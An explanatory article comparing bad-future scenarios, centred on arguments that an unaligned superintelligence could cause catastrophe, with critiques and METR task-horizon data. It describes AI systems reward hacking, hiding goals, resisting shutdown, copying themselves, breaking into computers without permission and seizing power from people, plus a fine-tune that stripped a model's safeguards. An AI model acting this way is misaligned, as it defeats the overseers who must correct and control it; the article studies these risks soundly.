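# Bad-Future Scenarios: Unaligned Superintelligence and Runaway Climate Change Compared

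## What is a "bad future" scenario?

Futurists use "bad future" to mean a scenario in which today's worrying trends continue over the next few decades and end in disaster. No field has an agreed definition of the term. Two trends dominate these scenarios. Companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) that people may be unable to control, and burning coal, oil and gas is heating the planet.

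The central fear about AI is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Such a system would be unaligned, or misaligned, if its goals differed from what its developers or humanity intended, even if it had no malice. To track how fast AI is advancing, researchers often use the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

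In climate science, climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a new state, often irreversibly on human timescales. "Runaway climate change" is a popular term for warming that feeds itself and that emission cuts can no longer stop. Physicists use a similar term, "runaway greenhouse," for a far more extreme process in which a planet absorbs more heat than its moist atmosphere can radiate, until its oceans evaporate. Warming could feed itself for centuries without coming close to a runaway greenhouse.

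### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "bad future" has no single established origin, and may not have one, since it combines two everyday words. Its most persistent user is probably Gerd Leonhard, a futurist and keynote speaker based in Zurich. His short film *Twice Upon a Time*, which was online by December 2022, shows two versions of the year 2030. In the "lousy" version, a war that began in the early 2020s has left trauma and swollen military budgets, everyone lives under the threat of a nuclear incident, and huge numbers of people are moving north to escape deadly heat. Life expectancy is falling in many countries, and the internet is full of fake news and fake people. In the good version, the world has turned away from "climate Armageddon and techno-tyranny" toward cooperation on energy, food, water and health. The film presents climate and technology together with war and political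 decay, and Leonhard doesn't try to separate how much damage each of them does.

By January 2026 Leonhard's emphasis had shifted. He now had a project named "The Bad Future", and his manifesto *2026* blamed political and economic leaders, above all in the United States. He writes there that AI has become normal rather than evil, and that people adopted it faster than the internet, without the ethics or safeguards to match. An event page for the project, *Take back tomorrow, Videos and Slides*, omits heat from its four signs of the bad future: eroded democracy, weakened institutions, contempt for diplomacy, and a public life in which truth is optional. He discusses AI mainly as a race. In a talk to the London Futurists group that month he described an "AGI arms-race", and *Europe must Fight for the Good Future* ties American political decline to a reckless acceleration toward superintelligence.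 He treats superintelligence and AGI (artificial general intelligence) as the same thing, though most writers set the bar for AGI lower, at roughly human ability across most intellectual work.

Leonhard insists that the bad future is optional, and he follows his warning with a list of things Europe should do. He uses the term as a call to action and gives no probability for such a future. Others use it even more casually. London Futurists introduce the podcast episode *What the good future could look like* by remarking that many people find it depressingly easy to see how "bad futures" could arise, but they don't elaborate.

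### How bad is bad?

A bad future can mean anything from a miserable decade to human extinction, so comparing two scenarios requires first specifying how severe they are. In *The end of the world isn't as likely as humans fighting back*, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2013) mentions his own scale, which runs from 0 (a regional cataclysm) to 5 (the elimination of all life on Earth). Most arguments about AI and climate rely on a coarser distinction.

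A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. One widely used forecasting definition sets the threshold at more than 10% of all people dying within five years, or over 800 million deaths in a population of about eight billion. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

Global catastrophes and existential catastrophes overlap, but neither category contains the other. If a war killed a billion people in a year and the survivors rebuilt over the next two centuries, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If a misaligned AI took control permanently but kept everybody fed and killed no one, many would still call the event existential, because people could never again steer their own civilisation and most of what humanity could have become would be lost. Whether it counts as existential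 depends on what one thinks human potential consists of, which is a question of values.

The five-year window also matters, mostly for climate. If heat, hunger and disease caused 800 million early deaths spread evenly over a century, the toll would be as large as in a sudden global catastrophe, but it would not meet the forecasting definition, which was drawn up with pandemics and wars in mind.

### Scenarios, forecasts and backcasts

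A scenario is a coherent story of what could happen. A forecast is a probability for a stated event, usually by a stated date, such as "a 5% chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies in a five-year period before 2100." Forecasts can be scored once the date has passed. A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. A backcast is a scenario in which the writer takes the outcome as given and works back to how it came about.

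Scenario writers often deliberately omit probabilities. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of AI scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, which has described how the team built them. The team began with 25 factors that might shape AI's course and cut them to nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question. These included whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on dangerous models. Nine such questions give 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent or implausible, such as an all-out US–China AI race without automated AI research, grouped the rest, and revised the drafts with a panel of 20 outside experts. The published set, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios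 with two endings each, ranging from a plateau in which AI settles into useful narrow tools to a takeoff in which it accelerates its own development.

The team considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think through every path. Readers shouldn't estimate the odds by counting how many scenarios end well or badly, because the team left out some plausible good outcomes. For example, it excluded worlds in which powerful open-weight models (AI systems whose internal parameters anyone can download) spread without large-scale misuse. It explained that it did so because these worlds were less relevant to policy, not because they were unlikely. Climate researchers also use storylines, the Shared Socio-economic Pathways, but they pair theirs with modelled figures for the economy and society. Those figures make the pathways easier to check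 but don't by themselves make any of them probable.

### From a trend to a disaster

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay of July 2026 by an author with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, is a backcast in the strict sense. He assumes that the transition to AGI "has gone very badly" for the United States or for humanity and looks for the routes. (The year is not literal; he would accept 2035 or 2040.) He finds five families of them, which can overlap:

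- people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon;
- misaligned AI escapes human control;
- a few people use AI to concentrate wealth or political power in their own hands;
- AI tips the balance between countries toward authoritarian states;
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up and no single cause is to blame.

He guesses that if things do go badly, the hot mess will be the reason, and he compares it to the First World War, which became something no party intended.

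In rough outline, his example begins with people losing jobs and blaming AI, fairly or not. Public anger slows the building of data centres, computing power runs short, and AI companies reserve what they have for their most lucrative clients. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does serious but limited harm. The US government panics and keeps all new models from general release, so the best systems are used only inside the laboratories and for national security. As rumours about these systems spread, China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Each side acts out of fear of the other, and eventually one believes it has a lead that will not last and strikes first.

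No step in the chain needs a superintelligence, or even a technical breakthrough. The scenario starts close to the present (the author notes that dislike of AI already unites voters of both American parties), and each later step is a recognisable reaction to the one before. A writer turns a trend into a scenario by extending it, asking who would respond and how, and continuing until the responses make matters worse.

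The essay does not estimate the probability that the transition will go badly. Its guess about the hot mess is conditional and concerns which bad future is most likely if there is one. To use made-up figures, a reader who gave a bad outcome a 10% chance, and the hot mess a 60% chance if the outcome was bad, would give the hot mess a 6% chance overall. The author thinks the years after 2030 will more likely than not be very good.

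"Slopworld 2035", a short story with a long commentary by its author, runs forwards instead and ends in a nuclear war. Its AI is dumber than people. A company named Vastum buys an architecture firm, fires nearly all the architects and sells buildings designed by a chatbot. The chatbot keeps failing, so Vastum secretly has underpaid workers in India take over whenever a customer gets frustrated. The buildings are dreadful but cheap, and other industries follow. Most experts disappear, and the few who remain spend their time fixing the AI's mistakes. The war starts after a true believer in AI puts one in charge of nuclear early warning and it mistakes a cluster of escaped balloons for incoming missiles.

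The commentary matters more here than the plot because it lists the present-day developments behind the story. The hidden workers are based on Amazon's "just walk out" shops, where staff in India reviewed 70% of the supposedly automatic transactions. The misplaced trust is based on cases such as the lawyers who filed court papers with citations that a chatbot had invented. The story also draws on benchmark scores that overstate what a system can do on the job, the growing political power of the very rich, and the first military uses of machine learning to pick targets.

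The story cites language models' poor results on olympiad mathematics, which are now dated. By July 2026, the backcast could cite an OpenAI model that had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The story can still hold, because its danger comes from trust growing faster than ability, and ability may grow a good deal without catching up.

The author rates the whole scenario as very unlikely, though likelier than the usual stories about an all-powerful machine, since it requires much less advanced technology and could happen even with a friendly AI. The main reason for doubt is that the public already distrusts technology companies, and a backlash would probably bring regulation long before the missiles were launched. The author therefore had to assume a turn toward oligarchy extreme enough to shut the opposition out of power. Most of the plot depends on this assumption, although the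 story's details come from real trends.

### Why detail convinces

If a story has five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of coming true, even though every step looks likely. Adding a sixth step can't raise that chance, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the last term is never more than 1. The hot-mess story has roughly ten steps. At 80% each, they would all come true about 11% of the time, and several of them look considerably less likely than 80%.

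People tend to judge a scenario more probable when added detail makes it easier to explain. In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The combination cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, because the suspension occurs whenever both events do. But each forecaster saw only one version, and the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension that the other version lacked.

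Another of their experiments shows how much the causal link contributes. They asked students which was more probable for a man picked at random from a health survey: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. A majority, 58%, chose the longer description. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. Age seems to explain the heart attack, and people apparently judged the probability of the pair by the strength of that explanation. Every plausible motive or well-placed trigger in a bad-future scenario makes it seem more probable in the same way, both to readers and to the writer.

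None of this makes disaster improbable. The probability of one story is only a lower bound on the probability of its ending, because the same ending can come about in other ways. Ten mutually exclusive stories at 3% each would add up to a 30% chance of disaster, though a reader would be right to disbelieve each one. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that judging by scenarios favours an outcome reached by a chain of likely steps over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. A vivid account of one path can therefore make that path seem too likely and disaster as a whole too unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability.

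### Lazy futurism, or a test of plans?

Some of the harshest critics of doom stories are futurists. Cascio calls the stories simplistic, because real disasters hit some places far harder than others, usually the poorest. He also calls them lazy, because imagining horrors is much easier than working out how different communities would fight back. He argues that they backfire too, because people who see no way out give up and spend their effort on something more enjoyable. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, adds that fiction writers have to entertain and are accountable to almost nobody if they mislead people about the future. He borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for a debate that swings between utopia and catastrophe and ignores the many outcomes in between.

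The charge of laziness applies to much of the genre. It applies partly to "Slopworld 2035", where the author includes a resistance but makes it lose. The claim about backfiring is harder to judge, because Cascio presents it as common sense and gives no data. Futurists also disagree about it. David Wood, who chairs London Futurists, wrote a story set on the first day of a 2036 without humans. In *Dateline*, Wood (2024) calls it a "self-unfulfilling scenario", told so that it will not happen. The narrator of Leonhard's film believes that mindsets usually fulfil themselves, and if he is right, Wood's method is dangerous. *Denying Dystopia*, a polemic against the critics, compares the demand for hopeful endings to forbidding a doctor to diagnose cancer unless there is a cure. Cascio has some sympathy with that side. In another essay, which io9 summarised in *Why the future needs danger*, he argued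 that fear of the future is crucial to predicting what comes next.

The better reason to write bad futures is that a story is an easy way to find out whether a plan that looks sensible against one danger may worsen another. The Centre for Future Generations calls this stress-testing, which means running a policy through each scenario and keeping what holds up in most of them. The July 2026 backcast works as such a test. After the attack in the hot-mess story, the government keeps the most capable models from the public, an obvious precaution against misuse by terrorists, but the resulting secrecy frightens China into a race.

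## How could an unaligned superintelligence cause a catastrophe?

The disasters in "Slopworld 2035" and the hot-mess story result mostly from human error and fear. AI itself plays a larger part in the best-known argument that it could cause a catastrophe. According to this argument, AI may come to exceed people in the skills that confer power, and training does not reliably determine what such a system aims at. Many different aims would give it reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. A capable enough system could succeed, and people could then no longer correct it.

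In *Which Future?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2026) summarises a scenario in which a superintelligence goes rogue, becomes extremely powerful and destroys humanity. It does so without malice, because destroying humanity is convenient for its goals, much as people have wiped out other species. Nielsen finds an early version of this argument in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He lists Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) among its influential modern statements, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states the conclusion in its strongest form.

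*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, presents a more cautious version of the argument, broken into premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk.

### From skills to power

The dangerous system Carlsmith describes has three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out, and its model of the world is accurate enough to represent what it could gain from power over people. It doesn't have to outperform people at everything, so it could be less capable than a superintelligence.

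The trouble with goals starts with how developers build these systems. They mostly reward behaviour that looks right instead of writing a goal into the machine, and the reward is only a proxy for what they want. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that learned to race a boat. Its trainers rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, so it drove in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. Another system, trained by people who rated its attempts to grasp an object, learned to place its hand so that it only looked as if it was grasping. Carlsmith says both faults are easy to fix, but he worries about the same fault in a system whose work people can't follow, because they would be rating what they think it did rather than what it actually did.

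A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys as well, and when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This is easy to see in a simple game, but it might go unnoticed in a more capable system, especially if the system did better by hiding its goal.

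An AI with odd goals could be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the thesis, stated by Bostrom in 2012, that certain means are useful for a wide range of ends. These means are usually said to include survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Suppose, to adapt an example of Carlsmith's, that an AI runs an electricity grid and has acquired the goal of sending all the power to one town. It can't do that once an engineer has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent the switch-off even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. It would have the same reason if its goal were to spread the power evenly.

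OpenAI saw a rudimentary case of this in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. It rewarded one team of AIs for staying out of sight and the other for seeing them. The hiders learned to drag blocks into place and lock them as barricades. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over the barricades, and the hiders then learned to seize the ramps first. OpenAI had not rewarded either team for controlling objects. Carlsmith cautions, however, that the designers seem to have been testing whether tool use would emerge and weren't trying to discourage it.

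According to Carlsmith, an unaligned superintelligence might try to gain power by copying itself elsewhere, acquiring money and computing power, hacking, misleading its overseers, making people depend on it, or weakening the institutions that might respond. A system with long-term goals could behave well for years after its release to avoid detection, then openly seize power once its chances of success had improved. Meanwhile, developers who accept higher costs or lower performance for safety may fall behind those who don't.

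### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith estimated a probability for each premise. Each estimate in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and all refer to the period up to 2070. The running product is each estimate multiplied by all those above it.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
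| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

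His two 40% estimates are the most hopeful. He thinks a fully aligned system would be very hard to build, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and training that punishes visible power-seeking might help a lot. On the fifth claim, a trillion dollars of damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control, and a world that had just suffered it might respond effectively.

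The result also depends heavily on those two figures. If both are 80% instead of 40%, the product rises to about 21%, and if both are 20%, it falls to 1.3%, so two people who agree on everything else could differ by a factor of sixteen. If one figure doubles and the other halves, the product stays at 5.1%, so people who agree on the total may still disagree about the reasons. A reader who treats the first two claims as certain and changes nothing else gets just under 10%.

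In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the report still gives the six original figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits his central guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. His original 5% estimate is best read as one careful person's judgement in 2021. The list of premises has lasted better, and it lets people see where they disagree.

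Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps may also bias the estimate. Carlsmith treats his product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a more basic objection, that Carlsmith asks how likely people are to run into a catastrophe rather than how likely they are to reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely improbable. Eli suspects that Carlsmith's framing lowers everyone's estimates because it treats safety as the default and catastrophe as what needs explaining.

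Carlsmith tried a version with three premises (65% × 35% × 20%) and again got about 5%, but he had already grown used to his own numbers, so this is a weak check. Other biases may push the estimate up. He mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He also has a general sense that visions of the future this specific tend to be wrong.

### How much power would it seek?

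Thorstad criticizes instrumental convergence by separating three claims that people tend to conflate. It is hard to deny that power would help an agent reach most goals. But it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue power, still less that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the catastrophe argument requires. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

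Thorstad makes a similar point about misalignment. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument for catastrophe requires a system that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad sees no good reason to expect training to go that badly wrong. The agent that hoarded keys was very simple, whereas a language model has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge and can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

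That answer is evidence that the model recognises a monstrous plan when somebody describes one. It is much weaker evidence about what a system will do during long, unsupervised work, where nobody points out that a plan is monstrous. A deceptive system would have given the same answer, and Thorstad himself notes that a system trying to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it.

Carlsmith had already responded to the objection that most people aren't hungry for power, arguing that their restraint depends heavily on circumstances. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is huge and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People also live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws that can punish them. A system far more capable than everyone around it would face fewer of these checks, so its restraint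 would have to come from its values. The bank example is therefore reassuring only to those who think training will instil values about as good as Thorstad's.

The two also differ over how many systems have to go wrong. Thorstad attacks a claim about what a wide range of intelligent agents would do, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns only some deployed systems. If thousands of organisations run such systems, a few bad ones could cause serious trouble even if most are safe. To defeat humanity, though, the bad ones would have to overcome people using the safe ones.

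In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a precise sense of "most", most goals make it better for an agent to keep its options open, and shutdown removes nearly all of them. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three states and settle in whichever it likes. If four different rewards are assigned to these four states in every possible order, shutdown is the agent's best choice only when it gets the highest reward, which happens in a quarter of the orders. With more states in the room, the share would be smaller.

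Thorstad answers with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of linked states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the highest reward is there nine times in twelve. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to stay in Dreamland forever, and the danger would be absurdly easy to prevent. If a clever agent would instead treat all the Dreamland states as one outcome, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

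Thorstad's deeper objection is that an agent's goals aren't assigned at random. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but he doesn't think his preference is a matter of luck, because his upbringing didn't select it at random. This seems right, and it makes the theorem much weaker as a prediction. How well training instils goals is still an empirical question, and Thorstad hasn't answered it either. He claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI would seek catastrophic amounts of power. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he names this step as one of the places where his own abstractions are most likely to mislead.

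### What extinction would take

Other critics assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence arrives, and ask what it could physically do. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers from Montreal and Google wrote an essay for the magazine *Noema* soon after leading AI experts signed a statement on extinction risk in May 2023. They write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering its environment, and they think none of these fits AI. People supply its electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would presumably see that it needs them and try to preserve them. To manage without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and robotics advances far more slowly than software. It could kill with weapons of mass destruction only if it had control of them. Each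 of these developments would be visible and give people a chance to step in.

An AI's dependence on people is real, but it gives the AI a reason to keep them alive and working, and the AI could do that and still take control away from them. Carlsmith's argument ends in disempowerment and doesn't require any deaths. The dependence would also end if the factories became automatic, and a system with long-term goals could wait for that. The essay cites the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, to show that intelligence doesn't decide who survives. But the same example shows that one form of life can destroy others without hunting them or intending anything.

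The essay's strongest argument is about time. Automating a whole industrial supply chain would be slow and impossible to hide, which is a serious problem for any scenario in which catastrophe comes overnight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to take decades to transform the economy. Companies would try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that badly misread its instructions would fail early. This argument works well against misalignment caused by such misunderstandings, but less well against a system that understands its instructions perfectly and behaves until it has wide freedom to act. It is weaker still where competition leads the least careful company or government to skip the trial period.

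### The slow route

Checkpoints help only if people want to stop at them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people keep going, with a sensible reason at every step, until they can no longer control where they are heading. This scenario doesn't require any AI to plot against people or suddenly become much more capable.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and governments serve people, to the extent that they do, partly because of votes and boycotts but more because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Firms have to hire people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology tends to die out if it ruins the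 communities that believe in it.

If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed for it and lose much of their leverage. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some governments with large oil revenues depend less on their citizens. If policing is automated, governments also no longer depend on officers who could refuse orders.

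Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem elsewhere, because people would then depend on the state for their living just when the state no longer depended on them. They expect other remedies to move the problem too, because companies can use wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws bring in more wealth.

In the milder version of this outcome, people could stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, while the economy turns toward purposes they neither choose nor understand. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until ordinary people can't afford necessities. On this view, even the mild version is existential, because people could no longer direct the economy toward their own ends.

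The slow and sudden routes would give different warnings. Before a sudden takeover, the signs would be incidents such as a system lying about its goals, copying itself without permission or resisting shutdown. Carlsmith expects a good number of these "warning shots" before any failure that does damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. But a more capable system would be better at hiding such behaviour, so a year without incidents might mean the problem had gone away or got worse.

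On the slow route, little would be hidden, and the warning signs would appear in statistics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount these systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. These figures could change gradually for years without alarming anybody. In the authors' simplified model, wages rise through the early years of automation, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. Rising wages would therefore offer little reassurance, and no threshold on any of the measures marks the point of no return. A government might have decades to respond, but nothing that looked like an emergency would prompt it to act.

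Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies argue, organise and push back, so he finds it implausible that one would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He also points out that people act on what they expect. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could change politics long before AI was able to do so, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can start a run that ruins a healthy bank.

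Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance could fail because a strike achieves little when the employer has a machine to replace the strikers, and AI surveillance could break up protests before they grew. This is convincing for the late stages but much less so for the early ones, when people can still withhold their labor and their votes still count. The outcome may depend on whether enough people object while objecting still works. Even then, resistance doesn't guarantee a good ending, and in the hot-mess story it helps cause the war. Jedlička's "social singularity" is not reassuring either, since it is a rupture in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence, possibly before any such machine exists.

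### Would alignment be enough?

Nielsen believes that most of the danger would remain even if developers solved alignment and every AI did what its user intended. He sees a rogue machine as only one special case of a broader problem, which is that superintelligence would put enormous power within reach. In an earlier talk, he argued that many people find the rogue machine implausible and then wrongly dismiss the whole risk.

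Nielsen argues that a deep enough understanding of nature can serve both good and bad purposes, and he doubts that anyone can have the good uses without the bad. Quantum mechanics, for instance, led to semiconductors and nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that sped up research would also speed up dangerous discoveries, including some that nobody had looked for. For example, in 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield six megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would stay inert. Nielsen's greatest fear is a "recipe for ruin", a technology cheap and simple enough for a small group to make and powerful enough to end humanity. Bostrom has called the idea that such technologies exist the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, though nobody knows of one so far.

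Safeguards inside an AI would do little to stop somebody who wanted such a recipe. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that a few hundred dollars of further training undid the protections of an openly available model. Armies and some companies would want unrestricted versions anyway. Nielsen compares alignment to making matches safe, whereas cities rely on building codes, materials and alarms for protection from fire. By one estimate, fire safety cost the United States over $300 billion a year as of 2014. He also says that alignment work can add to the danger, because an obedient AI is a better product and better products speed up the race.

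Nielsen considers the best reply to his argument to be that people have usually let new technologies spread and dealt with the problems as they arose, and this time they would have superintelligent help. He doubts that this approach will keep working, because AI could produce new threats faster than institutions can change, and starting a fire is much easier than preventing one. Whether he is right depends on how many recipes for ruin nature contains and how much AI would help the defenders, neither of which anyone can measure yet. He may also underrate the benefits of alignment. If a handful of companies held the most capable systems and kept them both aligned and secure, the safeguards could last long enough for people to build better defences. But those companies would then hold a great deal of power, which also worries Nielsen.

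Nielsen's argument also affects how to read Carlsmith's estimate, which explicitly leaves out cases in which AI empowers the wrong people and cases of misalignment without power-seeking. Anyone who takes Nielsen's concern seriously has to add something to the 5%, or to the later 10%, for disasters in which the AI did exactly what somebody asked.

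## Do present trends in AI point toward that outcome?

Carlsmith's argument holds only if AI systems outperform people at skills that bring power, the systems pursue things their developers didn't intend, and companies release them anyway for fear of falling behind. There is some evidence on each point. AI systems' abilities grew very quickly in 2026, and some systems broke into other organisations' computers without permission. The companies building them paused several times, but never for long.

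### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system try each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

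P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% time horizon is only a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the length of task a system can handle depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, not how long it can work alone, and it averages over very uneven abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

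METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they take a person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly tripled each year. In January 2026, using a set with more long tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It added much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

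The most recent horizons are also the least certain. METR can locate a system's horizon only if it has enough tasks that the system fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update extends the range, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still say that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

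This uncertainty has a modest effect on projected dates. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a true value of 66 hours instead of 12 would put the trend only about nine months further along. A larger problem is whether METR's tasks resemble the work that people worry about AI doing.

METR uses self-contained tasks, scores most of them automatically, and compares the AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An experienced employee might do the same work several times faster. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of the tasks penalize mistakes and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate provides little information about reliability, and he considers unreliability the central weakness of these systems.

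METR's own November tests support part of this criticism. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that required judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a system on thousands of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody has an equally quick way to check whether a new research direction is good.

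In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares METR's benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's trend give a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure.

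A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so at the benchmark's pace, the horizon on real work would reach the benchmark's current level in 18 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark between June and October 2026, which would mean the gap is widening. Part of the gap exists because work that takes an expert nine minutes on a familiar project may take METR's contractors an hour or more, but even a tenfold correction for this would leave a threefold gap.

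The unevenness of AI abilities is only partly reassuring about the risk of takeover. Long-range strategy depends heavily on judgement, where AI systems are weak. Hacking is closer to the tasks in METR's suite because a break-in either works or doesn't, so AI could become dangerous at hacking long before it could run a company.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

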